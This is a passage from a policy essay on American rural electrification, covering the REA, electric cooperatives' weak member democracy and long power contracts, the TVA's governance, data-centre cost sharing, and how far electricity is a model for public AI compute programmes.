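The long-run part of the study compares counties where most of the improvement in access came in the 1930s with similar counties where it came in the 1940s or 1950s. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1930. By 2000, long after nearly every farm had power, the early counties had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs. In 1990 their houses and land were worth 10 to 12 percent more.

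Near cities, early power seems to have drawn suburbs, which pushed up land prices and displaced farming. In remote counties that got power early, farming stayed stronger, and by 2000 farm revenue per worker was 15 percent higher than in comparable counties that got it later.

These long-run gains are not necessarily gains for the country, because many of the extra people in a county that got service early would otherwise have lived in another one. But the study does show that a delay of ten or twenty years can leave a place with losses that it does not recover when service arrives.

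### Did it matter who owned the lines?

None of this evidence separates the effect of cheap credit from that of cooperative ownership. REA borrowers had both, along with engineering, legal and management help. A fair test would compare cooperatives with private companies that received the same loans on the same terms, but too few companies borrowed for that.

Some indirect evidence from the Mississippi hills, a poor area of small cotton farms, suggests that cooperatives spread access. Gaines and Davis collected records from 562 farms and rural homes with electricity there. Cooperatives served 466 of them, cities 50 and power companies 46. By the late 1940s, the area depended on cooperatives for most of its rural power. Power companies might eventually have served it, but they had shown little sign of doing so. In 1935, only 1 percent of Mississippi's farms had power from a central station.

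The economic benefits of electricity seem to have depended much less on who owned the utility. When Lewis and Severnini repeated their short-run analysis using only privately run power stations, the results were broadly similar.

Evidence on prices supports the same conclusion. In *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, Kitchens and Jaworski (2016) compared public and private suppliers' prices in over 15,000 markets, covering nearly all the electricity generated for American homes. Earlier research on large cities had found public power cheaper, but in this much larger sample the difference at typical levels of use was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940.

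Public ownership may have lowered prices even for people who never bought public power. Kitchens and Jaworski suggest that private companies had reason to keep prices down because angry customers could press their city to take over the service, while public suppliers faced voters and growing private competition. If they are right, comparing the prices of the two kinds of supplier would not show this effect. The price data are also consistent with public ownership having made no difference. They cover only households that already had a supplier, so they cannot show who would have extended lines to the rest.

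The TVA is the largest American experiment in public power, and economists disagree about its effects. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares the TVA's 163 counties with similar counties elsewhere. One comparison group consists of places that would have had similar regional authorities, which Congress considered in the 1930s and 1940s but never created. Those places show roughly what might have happened in the Tennessee Valley without the TVA.

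Between 1940 and 1960, when most of the federal money arrived, farm and manufacturing employment each grew roughly 10 to 12 percentage points per decade faster in the TVA region than in the comparison groups. Federal support then fell sharply. The gains in farming disappeared over the next forty years, while manufacturing kept growing faster than elsewhere. Kline and Moretti put the programme's long-run benefits at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion. Those benefits come from the direct effect of better infrastructure on productivity. Factories clustering in the valley brought further gains, but equal losses in the rest of the country cancelled them out.

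This is good evidence that large public investment can change a poor region for decades, but weak evidence about public power, because the TVA also built roads, a 650-mile navigation canal, flood defences and schools. Kline and Moretti say their data cannot separate the effects of each. At its peak in the early 1950s, the federal subsidy was worth about $750 a year to a typical household, around a tenth of its income. A private company with the same subsidy and instructions might have achieved much the same.

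Kitchens (2014), however, finds in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development* that the TVA had little impact on economic growth in the South. He attributes this to the authority's history and the contracts it signed to expand. The two findings differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. According to Kline and Moretti, Kitchens isolates the effect of the TVA's electricity by comparing counties near its dams with others in the same state, while their own study compares the whole region with other regions. In an earlier version of his work, Kitchens also found that households in counties with TVA contracts paid about as much for power as those elsewhere, although large manufacturers paid less. The dams, roads and canal probably helped the region a great deal, but the TVA's ownership of the power supply may have added little for ordinary households.

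### Who waited longest

The REA's lending rules left poor and remote farms waiting. The gaps were still wide in 1950, according to USDA:

| Farms with electricity | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| West | 86.5% | 94.5% |
| North | 81.4% | 95.7% |
| South | 70.5% | 90.4% |
| Lowest class of commercial farm, whole country | 60.8% | 84.2% |
| Lowest class of commercial farm, South | 57.5% | 82.9% |

Mississippi was further behind than most. Gaines and Davis report that 19 percent of its farms had power in 1945, compared with 46 percent nationally. By the middle of 1951 the share had reached 62 percent, compared with 84 percent nationally.

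Some people living on farms with electricity had none in their homes. Gaines and Davis surveyed farms that already had a connection and found wiring in every farm operator's house, but in only 55 percent of the houses of sharecroppers and labourers. (A sharecropper worked part of someone else's land in return for a share of the crop.) Some sharecroppers did not want responsibility for the bill. Many of the houses stood empty much of the time or were too dilapidated to be worth wiring, and some farmers were replacing their sharecroppers with machines.

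A cooperative could do little to get sharecroppers' houses wired. It lent its members money for wiring, but a cropper did not own the house, might be gone the following year, and had no reason to pay for improving someone else's property. Gaines and Davis point out that Mississippi's figures would look much better if the census did not count each cropper's unit as a farm, but that change would leave out many of the people without power.

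Many Southern sharecroppers were Black, so Black farmers were more likely to be among those who waited for electricity. The USDA tables sort farms by region and income but not by race, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. The North Carolina Rural Electrification Survey of 1934 used a "correction factor" that adjusted projections of electricity use by race, although it is unclear how much the survey influenced where lines were built. Harrison (2014) argues in *Power for All?*, a study of eastern North Carolina, that control over the electricity supply helped create racial inequalities that persist there. When he wrote, some towns in the region still paid far more for power than their neighbours.

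### Why a nearby line was not enough

In 1940, 2.78 million American farms were within a quarter of a mile of a power line, and a third of them had no electricity, according to the Census of Agriculture. In 1945, 23 percent of farms that close to a line, or about 800,000, still had none. (Both counts include some farms that did not answer the question about electricity.) These families needed wiring, appliances, a steady income and, if they were tenants, a willing landlord, so more lines would not have helped them much.

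The Red Wing trial of the 1920s shows how much appliances mattered. Lewis and Severnini, who used the researchers' 1927 report, write that the farmers paid for their power at rates meant to cover its cost, contrary to Sablik's account. Only the use of household appliances and farm equipment was free. The farmers used 50 percent more electricity than the organisers had predicted, and about 70 percent of it went to household appliances, lighting and pumping water.

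Most farmers had no such help and built up their use slowly. The farms in Gaines and Davis's sample that got power in 1940 used an average of 409 kilowatt-hours in 1941 and 1,918 in 1949. They found that use depended mainly on time, income and the kind of farming, since dairy farms had more uses for electricity than cotton farms. The price of power and whether the farmer owned the farm also mattered. Across the whole area, the average price of power fell from about 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1940 to 3.1 cents in 1949.

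Federal credit made all this easier. The REA lent money for wiring. From 1934, the Electric Home and Farm Authority offered buyers cheap long-term loans for approved appliances, and the Federal Housing Administration backed loans for home improvements, including wiring. Lewis and Severnini say that this credit let virtually all American households take full advantage of electricity. The sharecroppers' houses in Mississippi are evidence against "virtually all," but the broader point is plausible.

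Electrification has since done less in poorer countries, and the most rigorous evidence comes from Kenya. In an experiment there, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram offered rural households grid connections at randomly chosen prices. Demand fell sharply as the price rose. Households that connected used very little electricity, and the researchers found no meaningful effects on their incomes, health or education over the next few years.

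In Rwanda the problem lasted much longer. Up to ten years after the grid reached 41 communities, nearly half of their households still had no connection. In the United States, the share of farms near a line that had no power fell by about ten percentage points in five years, despite wartime equipment shortages. The comparison is imperfect because a Rwandan community may spread over more than a quarter of a mile.

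Poverty alone may not account for the difference. Kitchens and Fishback note that incomes in many of the American counties were about as low as in developing countries today. But American farmers often sold products that electricity could improve, such as milk that kept longer in a cooled tank or chicks that survived in a heated coop. They could also borrow to buy the equipment. Lewis and Severnini suspect that credit is a large part of the explanation, but they do not test this directly. The Kenyan experiment varied the price of a connection, so it cannot show what would have happened if households could also have borrowed for a pump or a refrigerator.

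## Who controlled the cooperatives and the TVA once the lines were built?

Once nearly every farm had power, the cooperatives became permanent utilities, with managers, offices and customers who had nowhere else to buy electricity. Jeter, Thomas and Wells (2018) report a median of 12,000 customers per cooperative in *Democracy and Dysfunction*. The TVA also became permanent and is now the third-largest generator of electricity in the country.

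### Members in place of a regulator

The REA's model state law made members, instead of state commissions, responsible for keeping a cooperative's prices fair. They did this mainly through the annual meeting, where they elected the board, which hired the manager. A tenth of the members could also put a proposal to a vote without the board's consent. Any surplus belonged to the members in proportion to what they had paid. Jeter and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, think customer ownership can cost less than the alternatives because it avoids both a monopolist's prices and the expense of regulating one, but it needs members who monitor the managers.

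The REA's supervision was a second check on the cooperatives at first, but it has weakened. *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* (Smith 2026), a law-review article that calls for reform, reports that the REA's successor agency gave up many of its controls in 1995. The federal commission that regulates wholesale electricity has long held that cooperatives lie outside its authority. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that states may regulate them, but Smith, relying on Klass and Chan (2022), counts only seven states with full powers to do so in 2020: Arizona, Hawaii, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Maryland and Vermont. In most of the country, oversight is therefore left to the members.

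### How few members vote

More than 70 percent of electric cooperatives had turnout below 10 percent in board elections held between 2006 and 2011, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016). Smith and other critics rely heavily on this figure. The institute, which campaigns for locally owned energy, got its data from the Department of Agriculture.

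Turnout figures may also overstate member participation at some cooperatives. Citizens Electric in Missouri regularly recorded turnout above 90 percent, more than double the next highest, probably because a committee appointed by its board can vote on behalf of any member who once used a proxy ballot and has not returned a ballot in the current election.

Kenkel, in *How Democratic is Your Cooperative?*, gives figures for other kinds of election, which help to put the electric cooperatives in context:

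| Election | Approximate turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential | 60% | Kenkel |
| US municipal | 21% | Kenkel |
| Shareholders of investor-owned companies | 13% | Kenkel |
| Cooperatives (average participation) | 6% | Kenkel |
| Kauai Island Utility Cooperative, Hawaii | 31% | Institute for Local Self-Reliance |
| Farmers Electric Cooperative, Iowa | 17% | Institute for Local Self-Reliance |
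| Roanoke Electric Cooperative, North Carolina | 4% | Institute for Local Self-Reliance |
| Jackson Energy Cooperative, Kentucky | Just under 3% | Institute for Local Self-Reliance |

Low voter turnout in electric cooperatives is not unusual for customer-owned organisations. Small, remote cooperatives have the highest turnout, often 20 to 30 percent, while those around cities often fall below 5 percent. Suburbs have spread into many territories that were farmland in the 1930s, and many of the newcomers do not know they are members.

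The history in Jeter and colleagues' article suggests that the early cooperatives were less democratic than Smith implies. Smith writes that the cooperatives have strayed from their democratic origins. In 1937, however, an REA employee claimed that no cooperative in Indiana, Iowa or Ohio had called an annual meeting to elect a board. Two years later, two REA staff members put "self-perpetuation of virtually self-appointed boards of directors" first on a list of problems. Attendance at most early meetings was 20 to 30 percent, which is higher than today but still a minority of members. In a Texas poll from the late 1940s, two-thirds of members did not realise that they owned their cooperative.

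Much of this was probably rational. People had joined to get electricity, and once the line reached the house they had it. The government lent the money to build, so few members felt like investors. Any surplus went towards repaying the REA loan, and later towards new equipment, rather than back to members. The average member's share of the cooperatives' equity came to $2,894 in 2017, but a member cannot sell that share or easily withdraw it. Voting meant driving to a meeting to cast one vote among thousands.

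Some cooperative leaders say low turnout means members are satisfied. Schneider, who wrote the university cooperative proposal, heard this from leaders of several large cooperatives and then from a staff member at one in Colorado. Stumo-Langer's *Economic Democracy and the Billion-Dollar Co-op* reproduces the exchange with the staff member. There is some support for this explanation. The chair of the Kauai board, Jan TenBruggencate, told the institute that turnout there jumps when prices are high or an issue is contentious. A cooperative can also serve its members well when few of them vote. Roanoke, where 4 percent voted, was one of the first cooperatives to let poorer members pay for insulation and other energy savings through their monthly bills.

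But TenBruggencate did not accept satisfaction as the explanation at his own cooperative. He said it would be "convenient" for directors to believe it, and that members might equally feel unable to make a difference or unqualified to judge the candidates. Satisfaction is an even weaker explanation where directors ran unopposed. At Jackson Energy, no sitting director had faced an opponent in the cooperative's 71 years until 2009.

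### Rules that favour the people in office

Randy Wilson, a folk musician, broke that run. He and his volunteers stood in shop car parks for weeks to collect the 500 or so signatures he needed. At the annual meeting, he lost by 740 votes to 151. The cooperative had collected hundreds of proxies, which let one member vote on another's behalf, and had handed them to people at the meeting. Those people were free to vote as they liked, but in practice they voted for the incumbent.

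Kentucky is one of the seven states with full powers over cooperatives, but this did not produce a contested election.

Smith lists several other obstacles. Many boards appoint the committee that nominates candidates. GreyStone Power in Georgia requires candidates to have at least an average credit rating. Organisers told Smith that a South Carolina cooperative kept a woman off the 2025 ballot over one bill paid a day late, under a rule they could not find in the bylaws. Middle Georgia's cooperative serves seven counties and held its 2025 election midweek in a single church, for an hour and a half. These cases come from bylaws, meeting notices and activists' accounts, and nobody has surveyed how common such rules are nationally. Signature requirements vary widely, though Smith says boards often demand "impossibly large" numbers. Shenandoah Valley asks for 250, while St. Croix Electric asks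 for 15, as does Middle Tennessee, one of the country's largest cooperatives.

Smith regards proxy voting as a tool for incumbents, but Jeter and colleagues complain that most cooperatives restrict it. They argue that members who cannot attend the meeting therefore lose their vote, and that challengers cannot gather support in advance as they could at an ordinary company. In their Tennessee study, three of the 15 sets of bylaws they examined allowed proxies and two allowed voting by post.

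Who collects the proxies probably matters more than whether the rules allow them. Southern Changes' *Southern Electric Cooperatives Still Segregated* describes boards that had employees ask for proxies while reading meters and collecting bills. The boards also refused to give challengers a list of members, and an outsider can hardly compete without one. The REA saw the danger early, and its model law banned proxies unless the bylaws allowed them, and even then limited each person to three. Postal ballots avoid the problem because members can vote from home without handing their vote to anyone.

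Low turnout can also help a challenger. In a cooperative with 12,000 members and 5 percent turnout, 301 votes are enough to win. But the challenger has to find those 301 voters and get on the ballot, and an incumbent board has some control over both. When turnout is low, the cooperative's own employees can sometimes decide the result if they are members.

Smith also complains that many cooperatives in practice give one vote per meter. Four adults who share a meter have one vote between them, while a business with several meters may have several votes. Giving a business several votes is much worse than making a household share one, because it lets big customers outvote small ones, which the founders meant to prevent. Smith's main example, Tri-County Electric in Texas, is based on complaints from its members. Tennessee's law, by contrast, gives each member one vote regardless of how much they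 invest or buy. The shared household vote goes back to the 1930s, when the REA encouraged husbands and wives to hold a joint membership so that women could stand for the board.

### Who sits on the boards

Few women or Black members won seats on cooperative boards. ACORN International's 2021 survey, *Electric Cooperative Board Diversity is a Failure in the South*, found that 93.1 percent of directors in twelve Southern states were white, compared with 56 percent of the population. Black people made up 6.3 percent of directors and 20 percent of the population, and Hispanic people at most 0.5 percent of directors and 19 percent of the population. About 87 percent of directors were men. ACORN International's *Beyond Backward* (2022) reports that in 2016 directors were 95.3 percent white and 90.3 percent male, so the boards had changed only slightly.

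ACORN, an advocacy group, could count only the directors it could identify, usually from photographs on a cooperative's website. Just 31 percent of Mississippi cooperatives published enough information for this. One Alabama cooperative took down its directors' pictures after ACORN drew attention to them in 2016. Comparing directors with a whole state's population is also imprecise, because cooperatives do not serve most of the big cities. Local comparisons avoid that problem. Black Warrior in Alabama covers counties that are 42 percent Black, and two of its nine directors were Black. Mitchell in Georgia serves an area split evenly between Black and white residents, and its board was entirely white and male.

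Some of this was deliberate. Leifermann and Wehner (1996), in *A Question of Power*, describe Southern cooperatives that local elites often used as private reserves of capital. Black farm families, who had often waited longest for a line, also had to fight for board seats. Smith, drawing on Leifermann and Wehner, recounts that Black members organised 21 campaigns and met threats, physical intimidation and manipulated election procedures. Southern Changes reports that boards abruptly adjourned meetings when it looked as though incumbents might lose. A few campaigns succeeded, and by 2021 three cooperatives in ACORN's survey, including Roanoke, had majority-Black boards.

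### Would more democracy change the decisions?

Smith thinks it would, and uses coal as the test. Coal made up 32 percent of the cooperatives' power supply in 2021, against about 20 percent of generation nationally. Between 2005 and 2019 the cooperatives cut their carbon emissions by 18 percent, while the electricity sector as a whole cut them by about 34 percent. Smith argues that cheaper renewable power was available, but that directors who never face a real election have no reason to look for it.

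Weak elections are only one possible cause of this gap. Smith says that cooperatives, as non-profits that pay no federal income tax, could not use the tax credits for wind and solar power until 2022. Many also had decades-long contracts to buy coal power. Members may not want what Smith wants, either. Wilson campaigned on energy efficiency and solar power, and said that the voters he met cared only about their bills. The Nation's *Economic Democracy and the Billion-Dollar Co-op* reports that the national association of cooperatives shifted its political donations from an even split between the parties in 2010 to 72 percent Republican in 2016. Rural voters were also moving toward the Republicans, so the shift does not necessarily mean that the association's leaders ignore the membership.

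The two articles also propose different remedies. Smith would use tax law. To keep its tax exemption, a cooperative must operate on cooperative principles and get at least 85 percent of its income from members, and members could complain to the tax authorities or sue if it fails to do so. This threat looks weak so far, because the watchdog Georgia Watch found five of the six Georgia cooperatives it reviewed compliant, even though most made little effort to involve members.

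Jeter and colleagues would let outside companies buy badly run cooperatives, so that managers would have to perform well or lose their jobs. State law makes this almost impossible now. In Tennessee, 80 percent of all members must approve a sale if the price is less than the cooperative's debts plus one and a half times its net worth. Even at a much higher price, the buyer needs a majority of all members, which is hard to get where fewer than a tenth of them vote. The evidence that takeovers would help is thin. The estimate they cite, a saving of at least $220 per customer a year, concerns mergers between small cooperatives and does not show that sales to private companies would lower bills. As an alternative, they suggest reviving the REA to finance rural broadband and supervise the cooperatives closely.

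### The Pedernales scandal

Pedernales Electric Cooperative in the Texas hills owed much to Lyndon Johnson, who dominated it as a young congressman. By the 2000s some directors had served for up to forty years. The board appointed a nominating committee, which voted on behalf of members who had given it their proxies.

One member asked the cooperative how to put solar panels on his roof. It had no programme for this, so he tried to raise the matter with the board, but he could not attend meetings, see records or even learn the directors' names. He and other members investigated, as did local newspapers, and they found that the manager had been stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars and that the well-paid directors were deeply complicit. Lawsuits, bad publicity and pressure from state legislators forced out the management and the board, and Smith reports that several people went to prison.

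The cooperative abolished proxy voting and adopted a bill of rights that opened its meetings, records and nominations to members. The new directors set a goal of getting 30 percent of the cooperative's power from renewable sources by 2020. But others on the same board added a fixed charge to every bill and blocked rebates for renewable energy, so open elections did not settle what members wanted.

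Reporters, courts and legislators exposed the theft. Elections could not have done so, because members knew too little to vote on it. Elections became useful afterwards. Two other cases are nearly as bad: the former head of a Georgia cooperative defrauded it of millions, and an Alabama cooperative went 38 years without a board election.

The cooperatives' defenders can fairly answer that there are almost 900 of them and that critics tend to cite the same few. Private ownership and state regulation do not prevent corruption either. FirstEnergy, an investor-owned company in Ohio, admitted in 2021 to a scheme in which about $60 million went to a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House, in return for a law that bailed out its nuclear plants. The national association has been less convincing on openness. In 2017 its chief executive praised "open and transparent governance" when explaining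 a new task force on the subject, but the association kept the task force's report private, according to the Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of utilities. The report later leaked.

### Contracts that outlast the boards

Even a local cooperative with an excellent board may have little control over its largest expense, which is power. Most local cooperatives buy their power from a larger cooperative that they own jointly with neighbouring cooperatives. The larger cooperative borrows heavily to build power plants, and its lenders want assurance that someone will buy the electricity. So each local cooperative signs a contract to buy all or nearly all of its power from the larger one for decades. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Re-Member-ing the Electric Cooperative* found that some of these contracts run past 2050 and forbid buying from anyone else.

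The arrangement lets small utilities borrow as a large one would, but it gives households only indirect influence over decisions. Members elect local directors, the local board helps choose the producer's directors, and those directors decide whether to build a plant that people will still be paying off thirty years later.

A cooperative can leave, but the other owners will want to be paid. Suppose ten equal cooperatives jointly owe $1 billion. If one leaves for free, the other nine each owe $111 million instead of $100 million, although they use no more electricity. An exit fee prevents this, and the owners argue about how to calculate it.

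One method charges the leaver its share of the producer's debt, minus its share of the producer's equity. If those shares are $100 million and $20 million, the fee is $80 million. A second method charges for the income the producer loses. If the leaver would have paid $40 million a year for another 25 years and the producer can resell the power for $30 million, the producer loses $10 million a year. At 5 percent interest, that loss is worth $10 million × 14.09, or about $141 million today. The second method protects the producer from its own bad investments, because the fee rises the more overpriced its power is.

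Cooperatives have paid large fees to leave Tri-State, a power producer based in Colorado. Its contracts ran to 2050 and let members supply only 5 percent of their power themselves. Kit Carson Electric Cooperative in New Mexico paid $37 million to leave in 2016. United Power, Tri-State's biggest member, paid about $627 million to leave in 2024, after years of dispute before federal regulators. It had roughly 110,000 customers, so the fee came to about $5,700 each, nearly twice the average equity that Jeter and colleagues calculated for a cooperative member.

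The TVA restricts its customers in a similar way, though they do not own it. It sells through 153 local utilities, some owned by cities and others by their members. When Jeter and colleagues wrote, a utility had to give ten years' notice to leave, buy all its power from the TVA until then, and get the TVA board's approval for any change in its retail prices. Tennessee cooperatives also interpreted an old contract as forbidding refunds to their members. One of them, Appalachian Electric, increased its members' equity from $64 million to $93 million between 2007 and 2016 without distributing any of it.

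In 2019 the TVA offered local utilities a discount of 3.1 percent on the basic wholesale charge if they accepted 20-year contracts. The contracts renew every year, so the end is always 20 years away. Nearly all the local utilities signed. Middle Tennessee has said that 80 cents of every dollar it collects goes to the TVA, which would make the discount worth at most about 2.5 percent of a member's bill. By signing, a board serving three-year terms committed the next six boards. Memphis, the TVA's largest local customer, would not sign. It looked into buying power elsewhere and then stayed on its older terms, which require five years' notice to leave.

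Even if a local utility leaves, a 1992 law lets the TVA refuse to carry other companies' electricity over its lines to customers inside its territory, so any new supplier would have to build its own lines. Four local utilities asked federal regulators to order the TVA to open its network, and in 2021 the regulators refused.

### How the TVA lost its overseers

The TVA's customers do not elect its board. The president appoints the members, and the Senate confirms them. President Roosevelt wanted an agency with the power of government and the "flexibility and initiative of a private enterprise." In *Not Just Another Utility*, Welton, Phillips and Luke (2025) argue that this combination has gone wrong, and that changes in the TVA's design explain its performance today.

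Early on, Congress supplied the TVA's money, the president chose its board, and local communities had a voice in what it did and how. Congress gave up some of its control in 1959 and again in 1998, when it made the TVA pay for its operations from electricity sales. In 2005 Congress set out to make the agency run more like a company, which limited the board's and the president's control over it. Meanwhile, laws, rulings and court decisions weakened the bargaining position of local utilities.

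They argue that the TVA lacks the usual checks on a corporation, because it has no shareholders who can sell their shares or sue, and no directors with a legal duty to shareholders. It is also a public agency that no longer depends on Congress for money. When the Biden administration set a goal of 100 percent clean electricity by 2035, its supporters hoped the TVA would lead the way. The TVA instead planned one of the country's largest expansions of gas power, over the objections of the White House and some of its own local utilities. In 2024, by contrast, solar power and batteries accounted for 81 percent of the new generating capacity planned nationally.

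The argument is persuasive about why outsiders find the TVA so hard to influence, but less so about how well the TVA performs. Welton and colleagues acknowledge that it charges less than investor-owned utilities in the region and emits less carbon, and it does both under the same weak oversight. Some of that advantage comes from its dams and from cheap borrowing, since lenders assume that the government would back it. Jeter and colleagues caution for this reason that low prices in Tennessee are weak evidence of how efficiently anyone there runs a utility. A better test would compare the TVA with a similar public utility that kept its overseers, but there is no obvious candidate.

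The people with a claim to control the TVA also want different things from it. Welton and colleagues admit that there is no shared vision for the TVA and that national and regional energy politics have diverged. They consider making the TVA compete for its local customers but prefer to restore political control, with a stronger board, more public involvement in planning, a clear mission and probably some money from Congress. But if presidents could steer the board more easily, the TVA's plans might change every four years, which is less time than it takes to pay for a gas plant.

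### A board that could not act

In the spring of 2025 President Trump fired two of the TVA's directors without giving a reason. The board needs five members present to act, and the firings left it with too few. The TVA kept running, but nobody could legally make the decisions reserved for the board. Trump has since filled most of the seats.

The episode is partial evidence against the claim that presidents have lost control of the TVA. A president may struggle to make the agency build solar farms, but he can disable its board in a week. By contrast, a cooperative's members rarely remove a director, and no outsider can remove all the directors at once.

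The firings set off an argument about selling the agency. Some observers thought the Trump administration might favour a sale as part of its dismantling of the federal bureaucracy. The Obama administration had raised the idea in 2013, and Trump's first administration had proposed selling the TVA's transmission lines. Others connected the firings to an article in which Tennessee's two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Bill Hagerty, criticised the TVA's leadership. The senators urged Trump to use the TVA to lead the construction of new nuclear reactors, much as NASA had led the space race, and did not want to sell it.

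A buyer of the TVA would get its dams and power stations, along with contracts that require most of the region's local utilities to give 20 years' notice before leaving. State commissions do not regulate the TVA's prices, so a sale without new regulation would give a private owner the monopoly that public ownership was supposed to make safe.

### Who pays for a data centre?

Data centre developers now ask cooperatives and the TVA for more power than some entire cooperatives sell. A 100-megawatt site running around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. At a household's usage of about 12 megawatt-hours each, the median cooperative's 12,000 customers use 144,000. If the data centre joined that cooperative, it would buy about six-sevenths of the power and have one vote out of 12,001. It would also have a claim on most of any surplus, because cooperatives divide surpluses according to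 what each member pays.

While the data centre operates, its payments can lower everyone's bills by covering part of the cost of poles, lines and staff. But the data centre may close or move before anyone has paid for what the utility built to serve it. Suppose the joint producer borrows $200 million at 5 percent over 30 years for new plant. The annuity formula used earlier for the REA's loans gives a yearly payment of $13 million. If the data centre leaves after ten years and nobody else wants the power, the producer still owes 20 payments, worth $162 million at that point.

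If the local cooperative has to cover the loss alone, each of its members pays about $1,080 a year. If the producer spreads the loss over 20 cooperatives of the same size, each customer pays about $54. Sharing makes the loss bearable, but it also charges households in 19 other territories whose boards may never have dealt with the data centre.

A careful utility can protect its customers by requiring a data centre to pay for new lines in advance, leave a deposit, or sign a contract to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia set up an affiliate to buy power for data centres on the open market, which keeps their demand separate from everyone else's. A cooperative that earns more than 15 percent of its income from non-members can lose its tax exemption, so a data centre large enough to push it past that limit must either join as a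 member or buy from a separate company.

A state commission can set such terms itself, after public hearings, for the utilities it regulates. In 2025 Ohio's commission ordered new data centres served by AEP Ohio, an investor-owned company, to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. In most states a cooperative's members have no such forum, and their protection depends on what their board negotiates.

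The TVA sets its own prices, and local utilities pass its costs on to ten million people. In November 2024 its board approved 150 megawatts for the Memphis data centre of xAI, now SpaceXAI, which buys its power through the city's utility. If the TVA builds plants to meet demand like this and does not charge data centres separately for them, households from Mississippi to Virginia will help pay for the plants. Its early record is discouraging, since Kitchens found that TVA contracts lowered prices for large manufacturers but hardly at all for households.

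## Where does the comparison between electricity and compute hold?

Writers compared computing with electricity long before the AI boom. In *The Big Switch* (2008), Nicholas Carr predicted that companies would give up their own computers and buy computing from central suppliers, much as factories had given up private generators for the grid. Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan (2010), in *Cloud Computing and Electricity*, agreed that both are general-purpose technologies that get cheaper with scale, but they named six weaknesses in the comparison. Computing changes much faster than electricity, adding machines does not help with every problem, and distance causes delay. Users have to redesign their work before they benefit, cannot easily switch suppliers, and face security risks from sharing machines.

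They had corporate software in mind, and some of these weaknesses matter less for AI. A public lender or a cooperative also has to ask whether its customers can leave and how long its equipment will last.

### Reaching the customer costs almost nothing

Electricity and compute providers both spend heavily before they sell anything. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips costs about $600,000 (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *DumpsterCluster*). Larger data centres also need less labour per server. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that one administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers in a very large data centre, compared with about 140 in a medium-sized one.

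Farms went without power, however, because of the cost of the last mile, the line from the network to the customer. A data centre has no such cost, because its customers reach it over the internet, and moving data through fibre is far cheaper than moving electricity through the grid. Delay is also a smaller problem than it was for the stock traders Brynjolfsson and colleagues had in mind, because a chatbot takes much longer to write an answer than the network takes to deliver it.

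Anyone with an internet connection can already use AI, and OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. Some people still lack a good connection (Pew Charitable Trusts put the number of Americans without broadband at 42 million in 2022), but they need better internet access more than they need compute. For everyone else, the remaining gaps are in price, large-scale use, control and skill.

Price becomes a barrier once someone needs more than a chatbot. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that rate, renting eight for a year costs about $165,000, more than most university laboratories can afford. Large users may not find the chips at all. When SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps customers find GPUs, looked for 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had none left.

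Control matters because the owner sets the terms. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, raised its prices by about 25 percent in July 2026, and its customers had no vote on the increase.

The need for skill may be the closest parallel with the 1930s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that factories took 30 to 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. At first they replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and cogs. The gains came when they redesigned production. Farmers similarly bought irons and radios first and water pumps much later. A compute programme that hands out GPU-hours without teaching people to use them would probably repeat that delay, which is the strongest argument for Frazier's proposed AI extension service.

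### Customers can leave

An electric utility is a local monopoly because nobody wants to build two sets of lines down the same road. Large firms own most of the world's compute, but none has an exclusive territory. A customer in Iowa can rent from a company in Virginia or Finland, and more than a hundred providers, buyers and sellers supply data for SemiAnalysis's price index. Sellers have a lot of power over price during a shortage, but that power could disappear when supply catches up.

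A compute cooperative therefore has no territory for a rival to break up with spite lines, and no captive members. The REA's borrowers repaid almost everything they owed, partly because their customers had nowhere else to buy electricity. A member of a compute cooperative could switch to a cheaper provider next month and leave the others with the debt. To borrow, the cooperative would probably have to make its members sign long contracts, as the electric cooperatives' power producers do. Private providers already work this way. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief said that a typical customer contract runs five years and pays off the hardware debt within that time.

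Being able to leave helps members of a compute cooperative because a poor board would lose customers, whereas a poor board at an electric cooperative can last for decades.

Customers can leave a supplier more easily when another supplier's product can replace what they have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought the comparison failed most clearly here, because electrons are interchangeable but a business that has built its systems on one cloud cannot simply move them to another. Open-weight models have weakened that objection, since many companies run the same model and a user can switch between them without much work. The security objection is still strong. A clinic that sends patient records to someone else's machines has legal duties and limited control, which buying electricity does not involve. This gives clinics a reason to want a service that they govern themselves.

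GPU-hours are also much less uniform than kilowatt-hours. According to SemiAnalysis, customers in early 2026 paid $14 an hour for short-term use of a B200, while some chips from 2020 rent for little more than $1. The newest systems run the largest models best, but H100s can be the cheapest choice for training. People who are promised a number of GPU-hours therefore can't know what they will get unless the scheme also specifies the chip.

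### Demand comes before supply

The REA had to persuade farmers to use electricity, whereas demand for compute already exceeds supply. CoreWeave reported in August 2026 that several customers wanted each GPU it brought online. A public programme would have to ration its compute from the first day, so its rules for choosing users would matter more than its marketing.

A public compute programme would also compete with private buyers for scarce parts. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were rising roughly fourfold and fivefold in a year, so some public money would go into higher prices instead of more compute. The REA could redesign its lines to lower the cost per mile, but a compute programme has to buy the chips that Nvidia and a few others choose to make.

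The shortage may not last. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rental prices to keep falling, but the decline stopped within months.

Electricity and compute also differ in the harm a customer can do with them. The REA had to ask whether a farmer could pay for electricity but had no reason to ask what he would do with it, whereas someone with enough compute can use it to attack other people.

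### What a cheap loan is worth on chips

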